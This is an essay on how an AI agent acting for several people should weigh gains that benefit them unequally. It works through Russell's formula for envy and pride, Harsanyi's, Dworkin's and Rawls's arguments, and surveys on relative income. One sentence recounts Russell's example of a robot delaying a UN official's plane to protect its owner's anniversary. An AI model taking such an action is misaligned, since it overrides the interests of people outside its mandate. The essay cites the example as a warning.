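# How AI systems serving many people should weigh gains that benefit everyone unequally

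## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI system that acts for several people will sometimes have options that leave all of them better off, but by very different amounts. Economists and philosophers have long argued about how to judge such unequal gains. AI researchers have taken up the question more recently, because a system that chooses on people's behalf has to weigh these gains somehow, even if only in whatever way its designers happened to build in.

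Two translators, Ann and Bo, share an office and an AI agent that looks for work, bids for it and divides it between them. On a measure of how well their lives are going, each currently scores 10. The agent then finds three ways to reorganise the business. Under the first option, Steep, it would pursue a large legal contract that suits Ann's training, and Bo would get a little of the overflow. Under Middle, it would pursue a mixture of legal and commercial work. Under Level, it would look for general work that the two of them would split evenly.

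| Option | Ann | Bo | Ann's gain | Bo's gain | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 10 | – | – | 0 | 20 |
| Steep | 30 | 12 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 42 |
| Middle | 24 | 16 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 40 |
| Level | 17 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 34 |

Steep, Middle and Level are all better than the status quo for both people, though Bo gains very little from Steep. None of the three, however, is better for both people than another. If the agent chooses Middle over Steep, Ann loses 6 points and Bo gains 4, and if it chooses Level over Middle, Ann loses 7 and Bo gains 1. So an instruction to do whatever is better for everyone rules out the status quo but doesn't help the agent choose among the three. And even if Steep were the only alternative to the status quo, it would still be an open question whether the agent should take it.

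### What the scores measure

The scores stand for well-being, meaning how well a person's own life goes, apart from any attitude to how others fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses the word for what is ultimately good *for* a person, and distinguishes this from moral value. Giving money to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but it is an open question whether the gift is good for the giver.

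The clause about attitudes to others is a stipulation, and not everyone would accept it. Hedonists think well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so for them the pain Bo feels when Ann pulls ahead makes his life go worse. People who equate well-being with getting what one wants will reach a similar conclusion if Bo wants not to fall behind. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also distinguishes a person's own well-being from their concern with other people's, and mentions considerable dispute about whether the two can be neatly separated. It is best to treat the distinction as an accounting convention. Bo's 12 under Steep covers his income, his free time and how interesting his work is. It leaves out whatever he feels about Ann's 30, which needs a separate entry.

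Comparing Ann's score with Bo's also assumes that a point means the same thing for both of them. Some economists have denied that such comparisons are possible. Russell quotes William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that every mind is inscrutable to every other, and Kenneth Arrow, who thought that comparing utilities between people had no meaning. Their objection applies to the claim that Ann is 18 points ahead, but not to the claim that both people gain, which only compares each person's position with their own earlier one.

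Utility, by contrast, is a number that represents everything a person prefers, including preferences about other people. The word used to mean pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, preference became the basic notion after the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. A utility number therefore doesn't show whether Bo ranks an option highly because it is good for him or because it lowers Ann's standing.

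Utility and well-being can differ. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences.

### Better off in what, and compared with what

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The idea became important to economists such as John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor because they had given up comparing one person's utility with another's, which left them few other standards for judging changes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* observes, the principle usually offers no guidance on public policy, because most policies hurt somebody. Versions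 of the principle differ in whether everyone must gain or some people may stay where they are, and in whether "better off" refers to preferences or to some notion of well-being.

An agent dividing up work could also look only at goods, meaning money, time and possessions. Suppose Steep raises Ann's income from 40,000 to 90,000 a year and Bo's from 40,000 to 44,000. That is a Pareto improvement in goods, and an agent can check it from the accounts.

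When everyone gains goods, everyone's well-being usually improves, but not always. In 1977 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" for a good whose value to its owner depends on having more or better than others. Suppose Ann and Bo both want the only flat with a garden near the office. When their incomes were equal, Bo had an even chance of getting it. Now Ann can easily outbid him, despite his extra 4,000. If the flat mattered enough to him, his life goes worse although he is richer, even if he envies no one. Bo's score of 12 already includes such effects, so Steep is a Pareto improvement in well-being. Whether it is also one in preferences depends on what Bo wants, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

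Every claim about a Pareto improvement also relies on a baseline, the situation with which we compare an option to see whether everyone gains. The status quo of (10, 10) seems a natural baseline for Ann and Bo, but others are defensible and change which options count as Pareto improvements. If Bo could have hired his own agent and reached 14, Steep would leave him 2 points worse off than that, while Middle would leave him 2 points better off. If the shared agent had already put Level in place, the baseline would be (17, 17). Steep would then leave Bo 5 points below the baseline and Middle would leave him 1 point below it, so neither would be a Pareto improvement in well-being, even though each option would still give Ann and Bo the scores in the table.

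### A formula for envy and pride

Russell offers a simple way to derive utility from well-being. He imagines a robot designed to help two people and supposes that each person's utility is their own well-being plus some fraction of the other's. If the fraction is positive, Russell calls the person nice. If it is zero, the person is selfish, and if it is negative, the person takes pleasure in the other's losses.

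Most of the negative cases, he thinks, come less from sadism than from envy and pride. Envy is unhappiness at another's being better off, and it falls if the other loses. Pride is satisfaction at being better off than another, and it rises if the other loses. Note 31 to his ninth chapter adds both to the formula. With simpler subscripts, Ann's utility is:

U_A = w_A + C w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

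Here w_A and w_B are Ann's and Bo's well-being, C is how much Ann cares about Bo, E is the strength of her envy, and P is the strength of her pride. Bo's utility has the same form, with A and B swapped and his own values of C, E and P.

Suppose that Bo has no particular concern for Ann and takes no pride in being ahead, so that his C and P are zero. His utility is then w_B − E(w_A − w_B). In the status quo there is no gap and he stands at 10. Under Steep he has 12 points of well-being and is 18 points behind, which gives:

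U_B = 12 − 18E

This is more than 10 only if E is below 1/9. Steep adds 2 points to Bo's well-being and 18 points to the gap, so the gain disappears if each point of gap bothers him a ninth as much as losing a point of well-being. Even mild envy is enough: with E at 0.2, his utility under Steep is 8.4, and he would rather the agent had left things alone. Middle gives him 16 − 8E, which stays above 10 until E reaches 3/4. Level gives him 17 however envious he is.

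So the same option, Steep, can improve everyone's well-being and still leave Bo worse off in terms of his preferences. This conflict doesn't arise for Ann, whose utility rises under Steep for any non-negative values of C, E and P. An instruction to take every change that benefits all users is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether "benefits" refers to well-being or preferences.

A person's utility can also rise while their well-being falls. If Bo has no envy and a caring factor of 0.5, an option outside the menu with scores of (30, 8) lowers his well-being by 2 points but raises his utility from 15 to 23, because Ann's gain pleases him more than his own loss hurts. Russell has a case like this in mind when he says that the arrangement may look grossly unfair and then asks the reader to imagine that the better-off person is the other's newborn daughter.

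Collecting terms in the formula brings out something less obvious:

U_A = (1 + E + P) w_A + (C − E − P) w_B

Envy and pride both subtract from the weight Ann gives to Bo's well-being. If together they exceed C, that weight is negative, and Ann would be happier if Bo's life went worse, even if nothing in her own life changed. This is why Russell says that envy and pride act like sadism and malice in the mathematics, however different they feel.

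It also means that caring can offset envy. With C back in the calculation, Steep raises Bo's utility whenever E is below (1 + 10C)/9, so raising C from 0 to 0.1 doubles the envy he can have and still welcome the change. An agent that watches Bo choose may not be able to separate his caring from his envy, because a Bo with C at 0.2 and E at 0.1 ranks every pair of scores exactly as a Bo with no envy and C at 1/11 would.

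Russell rightly calls the formula "somewhat oversimplified". Because E and P appear only as a sum, it cannot describe someone who hates being behind but gets nothing from being ahead. Once such a person takes the lead, the envy term changes sign and becomes a bonus. This doesn't matter for Bo, who is never ahead in any of the options. The formula can describe Ann as uncomfortable with her own lead only if she also cares about Bo. Inequality aversion, the willingness to give something up to reduce a gap whether one is behind or ahead, needs a different formula. Russell allows for more general models in which some people want to avoid severe inequality even if doing so reduces the total.

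There is also a more practical problem. Russell notes that people mostly envy what they can see, such as status and possessions. Bo sees Ann's new car but may not see the evenings she spends on contract law, which lower her well-being. His utility may then respond to a gap in possessions that is much wider than the gap in their well-being.

### How the question came into AI research

Much of Russell's *Human Compatible* is about a machine that tries to satisfy one person's preferences, while the ninth chapter is about a machine whose actions affect many people. A robot loyal only to its owner would be a danger to others. In one of Russell's examples, the owner has booked a meeting on her wedding anniversary with the UN secretary-general, and the robot resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. But a machine that considers everyone has to decide how to treat preferences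 that are satisfied by other people doing badly. Russell suggests, with reservations, giving envy and pride little or no weight.

Russell continued to treat the matter as unsolved. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person, and lists "relative preferences and positional goods" among the open issues, along with the preferences of evil individuals and the comparison of preferences between people. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* has the same list and refers readers to Hirsch and to Thorstein Veblen, whose 1899 book on the leisure class dealt with conspicuous consumption. The problem was already an old one in economics before it came up in AI.

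Meanwhile, researchers had begun to study the general case of one machine serving several people. They started from the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at first, and learns about them from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger et al., 2020) extended the model to several people. Because people want different things, the machine cannot match everyone's preferences perfectly, so each person has a motive to misrepresent their own. (Bo, for instance, might exaggerate his envy if he thought it would get him Level.) *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks that AI poses to whole societies, uses the term "multi/single delegation" for the arrangement in which many human stakeholders, the people whose interests are at issue, depend on a single system.

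In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents increasingly work for whole teams, although most are still built as if for one user. The interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users, so everyone's messages went into a single user's slot with names attached. They describe the agent's task as choosing the action with the largest weighted sum of the users' utilities, using weights supplied from outside and following rules about authority and privacy. They test whether models comply with explicit rules and leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work.

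A weighted sum also leaves open which quantity the agent adds up. If the weights are equal and the quantity is well-being, Steep has the highest sum at 42, followed by Middle at 40 and Level at 34. If the agent instead uses Bo's envious utility, and Ann's utility equals her well-being, Middle overtakes Steep once E exceeds 1/5. When E is between 1/9 and 1/5, Steep still has the highest sum, even though Bo would have preferred to stay at (10, 10).

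## The view that envy should carry no weight

Once Bo's envy is stronger than 1/5, an agent that adds up the partners' utilities will choose Middle, although Steep has the higher total well-being. Ann then gets 6 points less than she would under Steep, and it isn't obvious that Bo's envy should have that much influence, or any. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for ignoring envy. The problem has since come up in AI too, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists anti-social preferences among the difficulties acknowledged by people who want to align AI with human preferences.

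The view rules out only one reason for holding Ann back, which is that Bo dislikes her being ahead. An agent that gave no weight to envy could still choose Middle, for instance because it cared more about benefits to whoever is worse off.

### Harsanyi's argument

Harsanyi was a utilitarian, so he thought morality aims at the highest total or average utility. He understood utility as the satisfaction of preferences, and he insisted that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. His theory seems at first to have to count envy, since Bo wants Ann to have less.

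Harsanyi did allow one correction. People sometimes want things because they have their facts wrong, so he counted the preferences they would have if they were well informed and thought carefully. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a later paper, has the example of a pneumonia patient who asks for a useless medicine because he thinks it is the best one. His informed preference is for the medicine that works. Some envy would disappear under the same treatment. Bo may think Ann is spending her new income on holidays when she is actually paying off a debt. But he might also know exactly how her life is going and still hate it, so Harsanyi needed a separate argument for leaving envy out. It goes roughly like this:

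1. Our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy towards each of them.
2. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of ill will.
3. The social sum should include only preferences that can give other people some obligation to help satisfy them.
4. Sadism, envy, resentment and malice are all forms of ill will.
5. So all four drop out of the social sum.

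Harsanyi leaves the third premise implicit, but he needs it to get from what we owe people to what we should add up. He says that the envious person remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". Bo's income, free time and interest in his work still count exactly as much as Ann's. Harsanyi can exclude Bo's envy without giving up his principle that people decide what is good for them, because Bo can decide what would satisfy him without deciding what everyone else owes him.

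The second premise is hard to deny in the case of sadism. Amartya Sen, another economist, compared two societies in which each person's utility is the same. In one, the government has taxed a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person enjoy torturing the rich one. Anyone who looks only at utility levels has to call the two societies equally good.

Envy is a less clear case, because picking Middle over Steep may not count as helping Bo to hurt Ann. She has 6 points less than under Steep but 14 more than in the status quo. Covering this case requires a stronger premise: goodwill towards Bo cannot oblige the agent to withhold a benefit from Ann merely because he would dislike her having it. That is still plausible, but someone could accept the original premise and reject this one.

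The fourth premise is also questionable, because Bo's envy would fade if he caught up with Ann, not only if she lost out. In Russell's formula, envy of strength E adds E to the weight Bo gives to his own well-being and subtracts E from the weight he gives to Ann's. Only the subtraction is a wish for her to do worse. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the addition shouldn't count either, since it would give an envious person a bigger claim on the agent than a contented person with the same life.

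Some utilitarians think there is no need to exclude anything. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that in any realistic case the victims' suffering will outweigh what the sadist gets out of it. This overlooks the effect of numbers. Imagine that Ann has eleven colleagues, each of whom envies her with a strength of only 0.1. Every point she gains adds 1 to her own utility and takes 0.1 from each of theirs, so the total falls by 0.1. An agent that added up utilities would turn down a free benefit for Ann. (If people have a fixed amount of envy to spread over everyone they know, the effect doesn't build up in this way.)

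The most awkward objection comes from Harsanyi's own theory. He held that a moral judgement is one we would make if we had an equal chance of being anyone affected, with that person's tastes and psychology. Someone with an even chance of being Ann or Bo would have to take into account the possibility of having Bo's envy. With E at 0.25, the expected utility is 18.75 under Steep and 19 under Middle, so this person would choose Middle. Harsanyi can reply that the equal-chance test only ensures impartiality between preferences that already count, and that goodwill determines which ones do. But then the case against envy depends entirely on the appeal to goodwill.

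### Counting some people twice

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument, also in 1977. He distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

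Dworkin thought utilitarianism was attractive because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. Counting external preferences undermines that equality, because a person's prospects then depend partly on how much other people like them. In the office example, if Bo cares about Ann with a strength of 0.5 and feels no envy, each point of her well-being counts for 1.5 in the sum of utilities, and each point of his counts for 1. If he instead envies her with a strength of 0.25 and doesn't care about her, her points count for 0.75 and his for 1.25.

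The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Bo may want Ann to earn less as strongly as he wants a flat with a garden, but the agent would ignore the first wish. Dworkin later said that "double counting" was only a summary of his argument. The full argument considers people such as a Nazi who wants the preferences of Jews to count for less. A utilitarian cannot be neutral about this wish, because it contradicts the principle that everyone's preferences count equally.

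That is a good argument against prejudice, but it doesn't easily apply to envy. Bo can believe that Ann matters as much as he does and still mind that she earns twice as much. The double-counting objection to envy persuades only someone who already thinks that wishes about other people's shares give people no claim on the agent. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill at least offers a reason to think so.

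Dworkin's rule excludes kind preferences as well as hostile ones. In 1977 Harsanyi wanted to keep the kind ones, but his later paper excludes all external preferences from social utility. A sufficiently caring Bo would welcome the earlier option that gives Ann 30 and him 8. If the agent ignored his caring and insisted that everyone gain in well-being, it would refuse something that both partners want. The best reply is probably that Bo can still be generous with his own share. He can pass work on to Ann without the agent treating her interests as worth more than his.

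### Laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". He compared two ways of stopping nasty preferences from producing nasty results. An output filter removes certain options whatever people want, as legal rights mostly do. An input filter excludes certain preferences from consideration. Goodin argued that output filters are not enough, because a government that weighs a degrading preference disrespects its target, even if a right later blocks the outcome. In the office, a rule against taking away Ann's existing clients would be an output filter, but it wouldn't stop the agent from rejecting Steep because of Bo's envy.

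Goodin wanted to justify the filter, as far as possible, by appealing to the person's own preferences. One of his grounds is that people have preferences about their preferences. If Bo wishes he were not envious, an agent that ignores his envy is acting in line with that wish. Another is mutual forbearance, in which people agree to drop their meddlesome wishes if others do the same.

Both grounds depend on facts about Bo. He may not want to lose his envy, perhaps because he thinks it makes him work harder. And since he is behind Ann in both of the unequal options, he would have to give up more than she would in a truce about envy. They would have found it easier to agree on one before they knew whose training the contracts would suit.

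People also launder some of their own preferences. Goodin cites observers of Thai village meetings, who found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because community-minded values became more important during the discussion. He thinks some motives that are powerful in private are hard to put forward in public. If so, an agent that asked Ann and Bo for reasons in front of each other would probably hear less envy than one that studied their private choices. But Bo might feel the same as before and simply learn to talk about fairness.

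### Russell's proposal and his doubts

Russell has expressed different degrees of confidence about excluding envy. His 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list ways in which real people differ from the idealized agents of theory. One entry is "Nasty", and the remedy beneath it is to "zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". Taken literally, this sets both E and P to zero and treats envy the same way as sadism.

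In *Human Compatible*, Russell is more hesitant about envy and pride, because they are so widespread and may help sustain people's self-esteem. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites Harsanyi on the preferences of evil individuals but not on relative preferences. The AI alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout summarised the book's plan as "perhaps down-weighting motivations such as envy", which is milder than giving them no weight.

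Envy is common, but that doesn't show it deserves weight, since many prejudices have been common too. It does make excluding envy more consequential. A machine that excluded envy and pride would disregard part of what nearly everyone wants, while one that excluded sadism would overrule only a few people. The point about self-esteem is more fundamental. If Bo loses respect for himself when Ann pulls ahead, his own life has got worse, and part of what the formula records as envy arguably belongs in his well-being score.

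The compromise of giving envy less weight still lets enough mildly envious people outweigh one person's gain. If the agent halves the weight of envy, it takes twenty-one mildly envious colleagues, instead of eleven, to make Ann's gain count as a loss.

### Telling weak caring from caring mixed with envy

An agent has to identify a person's envy before it can disregard it. The slides that recommend giving envy no weight also name human behaviour as the source of information about human preferences, but behaviour may not be enough to show which preferences come from envy.

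With P at zero, the rearranged formula gives Bo a utility of:

U_B = (1 + E) w_B + (C − E) w_A

Multiplying a utility by a positive number doesn't change the choices it leads to, even between gambles. The agent can therefore learn only the ratio of the two weights, (C − E)/(1 + E), from Bo's behaviour. One version of Bo might care about Ann a good deal but also envy her (C = 0.5, E = 0.25), while another cares about her a little and feels no envy (C = 0.2, E = 0). The ratio is 0.2 for both, so they always behave alike. But once the agent removes the envy, it should use a caring factor of 0.5 for the first Bo and 0.2 for the second.

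| Option | How both versions behave | Caring, envious Bo with envy removed | Mildly caring Bo with envy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Steep | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Middle | 20.8 | 28 | 20.8 |
| Level | 20.4 | 25.5 | 20.4 |

Now suppose the client behind Middle withdraws. Both versions of Bo would choose Level over Steep. Without envy, the first would choose Steep, by 27 to 25.5, while the second would still choose Level. If the agent mistakes the second Bo for the first, it will conclude that he would want Steep if he weren't envious. He will then get 12 points instead of 17, because the agent wrongly believes he cares enough about Ann to accept the loss.

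The problem arises partly because the formula is so simple that envy becomes a bonus when a person is ahead. It is more realistic to assume that Bo feels envy only when he is behind, so his choices when he is ahead reflect only his caring. If he were asked to give up 1 point so that Ann could gain 3, and would still be ahead of her, the first Bo would agree and the second would refuse. But his choices reveal his caring only if he really has no pride. A person who is ahead, with caring (C) at 0.5 and pride (P) at 0.25, behaves just like someone with no pride and C at 0.2.

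An agent could ask Bo about his motives, though he might not know them or might prefer not to say. It could also follow Harsanyi's later view and ignore caring as well as envy. An advantage of this broader exclusion is that the agent wouldn't need to separate the two, because it would use only the well-being scores. But it would still have to estimate those scores. Informed preferences can't be observed directly either, and Harsanyi recommends inferring them from the person's own choices and from what other knowledgeable people value. An agent could estimate in the same way how much free time or interesting work is worth to someone like Bo, preferably from choices that don't affect Ann.

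### A complaint that looks like envy

Suppose that last year the partners spent their joint training budget on Ann's legal course and agreed that Bo's turn would come next, but it never did. The agent now proposes Steep, which depends on Ann's legal training, and Bo says he would rather leave things as they are. Someone who saw only that he prefers (10, 10) to (30, 12) could attribute this to envy with a strength above 1/9. An agent instructed to give envy no weight would then dismiss his objection.

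But Bo may have no ill will towards Ann. One way to find out is to imagine the same scores with a different history. If he would accept (30, 12) had Ann paid for the course herself, his complaint is about the broken agreement. If he were simply envious, he would object to the gap in either case. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, an essay on economic experiments, makes a similar distinction between spite, envy or malice and the punishment of people who violate social norms. Both can lead people to pay to make someone else worse off, so the choice alone may not show their motive.

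Harsanyi's list increases the danger because it includes resentment, which people often feel when someone has treated them unfairly. But his argument supports excluding resentment only when it amounts to ill will, and Bo can want the firm to keep its promises while still wishing Ann well.

Defenders of the view also reply with Harsanyi's distinction between personal preferences and moral preferences, which a person has when judging impartially. Bo's belief that Steep is unfair belongs with the moral preferences. It is a rival answer to the question the agent is trying to settle, so the agent should assess whether it is correct instead of adding its strength to the sum. If the partners agreed that Bo would have the next course, he has a claim on the budget whether he is furious or calm.

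Discounting envy but not legitimate complaints seems right, but it is hard to do, because the agent has to judge complaints on their merits before it filters any out. It also gives people who are ahead a reason to call every objection envy. An agent that cannot tell whether a complaint is legitimate or envious would do better to investigate it than to assume envy.

### Envy that hurts

The argument so far has concerned Bo's wish that Ann had less, but envy is also a form of unhappiness, sometimes a severe one. Suppose Bo sleeps badly and dreads going into the office, and this makes him worse off by a sixth of a point for every point of the gap. Under Steep he then loses 3 points and ends up at 9, which is worse than where he started. His score of 12 leaves out this pain only because of an accounting convention, and that is no reason to think the pain doesn't matter.

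Utilitarians who care about pleasure and pain would count Bo's pain like any other. J. J. C. Smart, who disagreed with Harsanyi, held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's, and the same reasoning applies to pain. Harsanyi could more easily leave Bo's pain out because he measured preferences instead of feelings. Yet his first premise is goodwill towards each person, and it would be odd to feel goodwill towards Bo but ignore Bo's sleepless nights because we disapprove of their cause.

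One compromise is to ignore the wish and count the pain, but this may give envy its full weight again. Bo's 9 points under Steep are what Russell's formula gives when E is 1/6. If his envy consists entirely of pain, an agent that counts the pain will rank the options just as it would if it counted the envy. Ignoring the wish then makes a difference only for people who want others to do worse but aren't distressed about it.

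There is also a reason to be wary of counting such pain. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. The distress is real, and if enough people feel it, a utilitarian calculation could favour removing the minority. Williams suggested that a utilitarian might disregard pain that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. This would exclude the majority's distress, but probably not Bo's envy, which need not rest on any view.

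Defenders can argue more convincingly that pain and hostile wishes call for different responses. Bo's wish that Ann had less can be fulfilled only by making her worse off, but his pain might be eased in other ways. The agent could find him more interesting work, or stop sending both partners a monthly comparison of their earnings. It can take his pain seriously without treating it as a reason to hold Ann back. Defenders can add that giving in to distress would encourage people to dwell on it or exaggerate it, while envy might fade if it never affected the agent's decisions. This is a guess about psychology and could be wrong.

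Sometimes no other remedy will work, and the agent must either disregard suffering it knows about or accept that Steep makes Bo worse off. Accepting this wouldn't necessarily give him a veto. With the pain included, Steep still has the highest total, at 39, just ahead of Middle at about 38.7. But an agent instructed to leave nobody worse off in well-being would have to reject Steep.

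## The view that the wish not to fall behind should count

An agent that gives no weight to envy may choose an option that it knows will make Bo miserable. Some critics think its first mistake was deciding which of his preferences were good enough to count. Economists usually treat people as the best judges of their own good. If the agent trusts Bo's judgment when he prefers free time to money, it needs a special reason not to trust it when he prefers not to fall behind.

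On this view, Ann's advance harms Bo. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, and their standard example is pollution. A factory owner may mean no harm to the people living downwind, and they may wish the owner well, but the smoke still damages their lungs. Harsanyi, in his argument from goodwill, treats an envious person as someone who wants help in hurting others, but people who would count envy think Bo wants the agent to take the harm to him into account.

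The economist Martin Feldstein argued in 1998 that when the rich get richer and nobody else loses income, this is a pure Pareto improvement, so governments should worry about poverty, not rising top incomes. He accepted that the argument fails for "spiteful egalitarians", who feel worse off when they see the rich getting richer. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, replied that one may reject such feelings on moral grounds, but only evidence can settle whether people have them.

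### Losses without ill will

Part of the case doesn't involve envy. Veblen described people who buy expensive things to show that they can afford them, which works only while most other people can't. Hirsch's positional goods also include things people want for themselves, such as a house with a view. He pointed out that if everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better.

The economist Robert Frank has written about these contests for decades, often using the example of schools. Parents bid for houses near good schools, but a good school is one that is better than most. If all parents bid more, half of the children still go to schools in the bottom half, and all the parents have bigger mortgages. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?* Frank considers John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He argues that this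 principle allows restrictions on many positional contests because, besides causing bad feelings, they impose large economic costs on people who can't easily avoid them. He proposes a modest remedy, modeled on the charges that some governments put on pollution, which would let people still pull ahead but make them pay something for the costs they impose on others.

Adam Smith noticed a similar problem in 1776. A day labourer in his time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although people in earlier ages had lived comfortably without linen. Sen later concluded that having less than others can stop a person from doing something basic, such as taking part in social life without shame. In the office, clients might come to expect the software and the restaurant dinners that Ann can now afford. Bo would then have to spend more just to keep the clients he has.

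Harsanyi and Dworkin could count all of these losses, because they concern Bo's own life. His score of 12 under Steep already includes his worse chance of getting the flat with the garden. If the agent estimates his envy, E, from how strongly he objects to Steep, it may therefore count the flat twice, once in the 12 and again in E.

A shared agent might also be able to end the contest. If Ann and Bo each work extra evenings to outbid the other, they each lose 2 points and end up at 8, with the same even chance of getting the flat as before. The agent could suggest that they toss a coin for the flat instead of working the extra evenings.

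### When envy is excusable

The political philosopher John Rawls defended a more limited role for envy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined envy as hostility towards other people's greater good even when their good fortune takes nothing away from us. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Like Harsanyi, he left envy out at first, assuming that people would choose without it. He then asked whether a society built on those principles would arouse so much envy that people should reconsider the principles.

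Rawls thought envy is excusable when a person's position is so much lower than others' that it wounds their self-respect and nobody could reasonably expect them to feel differently. He regarded self-respect as perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone needs, whatever their plans, so losing it is a real loss and not just an unattractive feeling. He thought hostile envy is likely when people lack confidence in their own worth, daily life keeps reminding them of the difference in a humiliating way, and they see no constructive way to improve their position.

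The agent has some control over the last two conditions. It can stop circulating the monthly comparison of earnings, and it can find Bo a course that would qualify him for legal work. If it does neither and then chooses Steep, Bo's envy is easier to excuse.

Rawls was mainly concerned with how the least advantaged members of a society feel about those above them, and he distinguished this from rivalry between particular people. Bo and Ann are closer to rivals, so his account applies to them only by analogy. The account is also less simple than the economists' argument, because an agent that counts only excusable envy has to judge what it could reasonably expect Bo to feel, instead of just taking his word for what is good for him.

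### Asking people directly

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In the first world of each pair, they would have twice as much of something as other people. In the second, they would have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. When the question was about income, 48 percent chose the first world, according to Harvard Magazine, and so were willing to be poorer in order to have more than others.

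The first world puts the respondent ahead of others and the second puts them behind, so they could choose the first out of pride, out of envy, or because a high relative income would let them buy the best houses.

People also care more about their relative position for some goods than for others. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects later surveys, cites a Swedish one from 2007 in which income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not. In a 2005 survey, people cared about their relative position in holidays and insurance, but cared more about it in houses and cars. If Bo is like these respondents, he will mind Ann's gain less when she takes part of it as free time.

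*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* is more sceptical, arguing that the answers depend on how researchers design the survey and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The first point is a good reason to put little weight on the 48 percent. The second is weaker because, as Luttmer explains, most people can't change what others earn. Someone who cares about relative income will therefore accept a pay rise just as readily as someone who cares only about their own, and the two will usually behave alike. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask how people feel when the incomes around them change.

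### Neighbours' earnings

Luttmer used a survey of people in American families, who were interviewed in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. They rated how things were going on a scale from 1 to 7. He matched their ratings to average earnings in their local area, which typically had about 150,000 people. His main sample had 8,944 observations of people living with a partner.

Without other controls, the coefficient on a person's own income was 0.20 and the coefficient on local income was −0.20. Taken literally, this means that nobody would be happier if everyone's income rose by the same percentage. With a more accurate measure of household income, the effect of a person's own income was larger than that of their neighbours' earnings. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that people gain something when everyone gets richer.

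Luttmer tried to rule out other explanations. To check whether people in rich areas just set a higher standard for calling themselves happy, he looked at measures that depend less on how people define happiness. People in rich areas also reported more worries about paying their bills and more quarrels with their partners about money, though he found no significant link to a depression index or to self-rated health. Because unhappy people might move to rich areas, he also compared the same people at two dates. The estimate was about as large, but significant only at the 10 percent level.

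Luttmer's further checks help to separate envy from competition for positional goods. If richer neighbours reduced happiness by driving up the cost of housing, renters should suffer more than owners, but there was no difference. If the harm came through local schools, it should differ between people with and without children, and it didn't. The effect was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, but not among those who often saw friends from elsewhere. These results suggest that comparison itself causes most of the harm.

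Another weakness of happiness scales is that they put answers in order, but nobody knows whether going from 5 to 6 is as big an improvement as going from 2 to 3. Assuming that some steps are bigger than others can turn a negative average effect into a positive one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) checks published findings for this problem. In one of the studies it covers, the effect of a person's own current income stays positive whatever step sizes are assumed. The effect of other people's current income is negative but not statistically significant, and it can become positive if the step sizes change.

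Luttmer's result looks sturdier. He found that people with richer neighbours were less likely to score at least 4, at least 5, at least 6, and 7. If all of these shares fall, the average also falls, however one spaces the answers. He left out only the two lowest thresholds, because very few respondents scored below them.

### Colleagues' pay and public tax records

The *Sacramento Bee* made a better test possible in 2008 by putting the salaries of California's public employees online. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the website. A few days later they surveyed everyone about their jobs, and they matched 6,411 respondents to salary records. The email raised the share of staff who used the website from about 20 percent to nearly 50 percent. At the Los Angeles campus, where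 the survey asked whose salaries people had looked up, most of the new users had looked up people in their own department.

Among staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered an index of satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The email did not make staff above the median any happier. These effects may seem small partly because they are averages that include people who ignored the email.

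Nobody's pay had changed, so the email could have hurt people only through what they learned. Card and colleagues also considered whether staff might treat their coworkers' salaries as a clue to their own future pay. In that case, learning that they earned less than others would have been good news, but the results showed the opposite.

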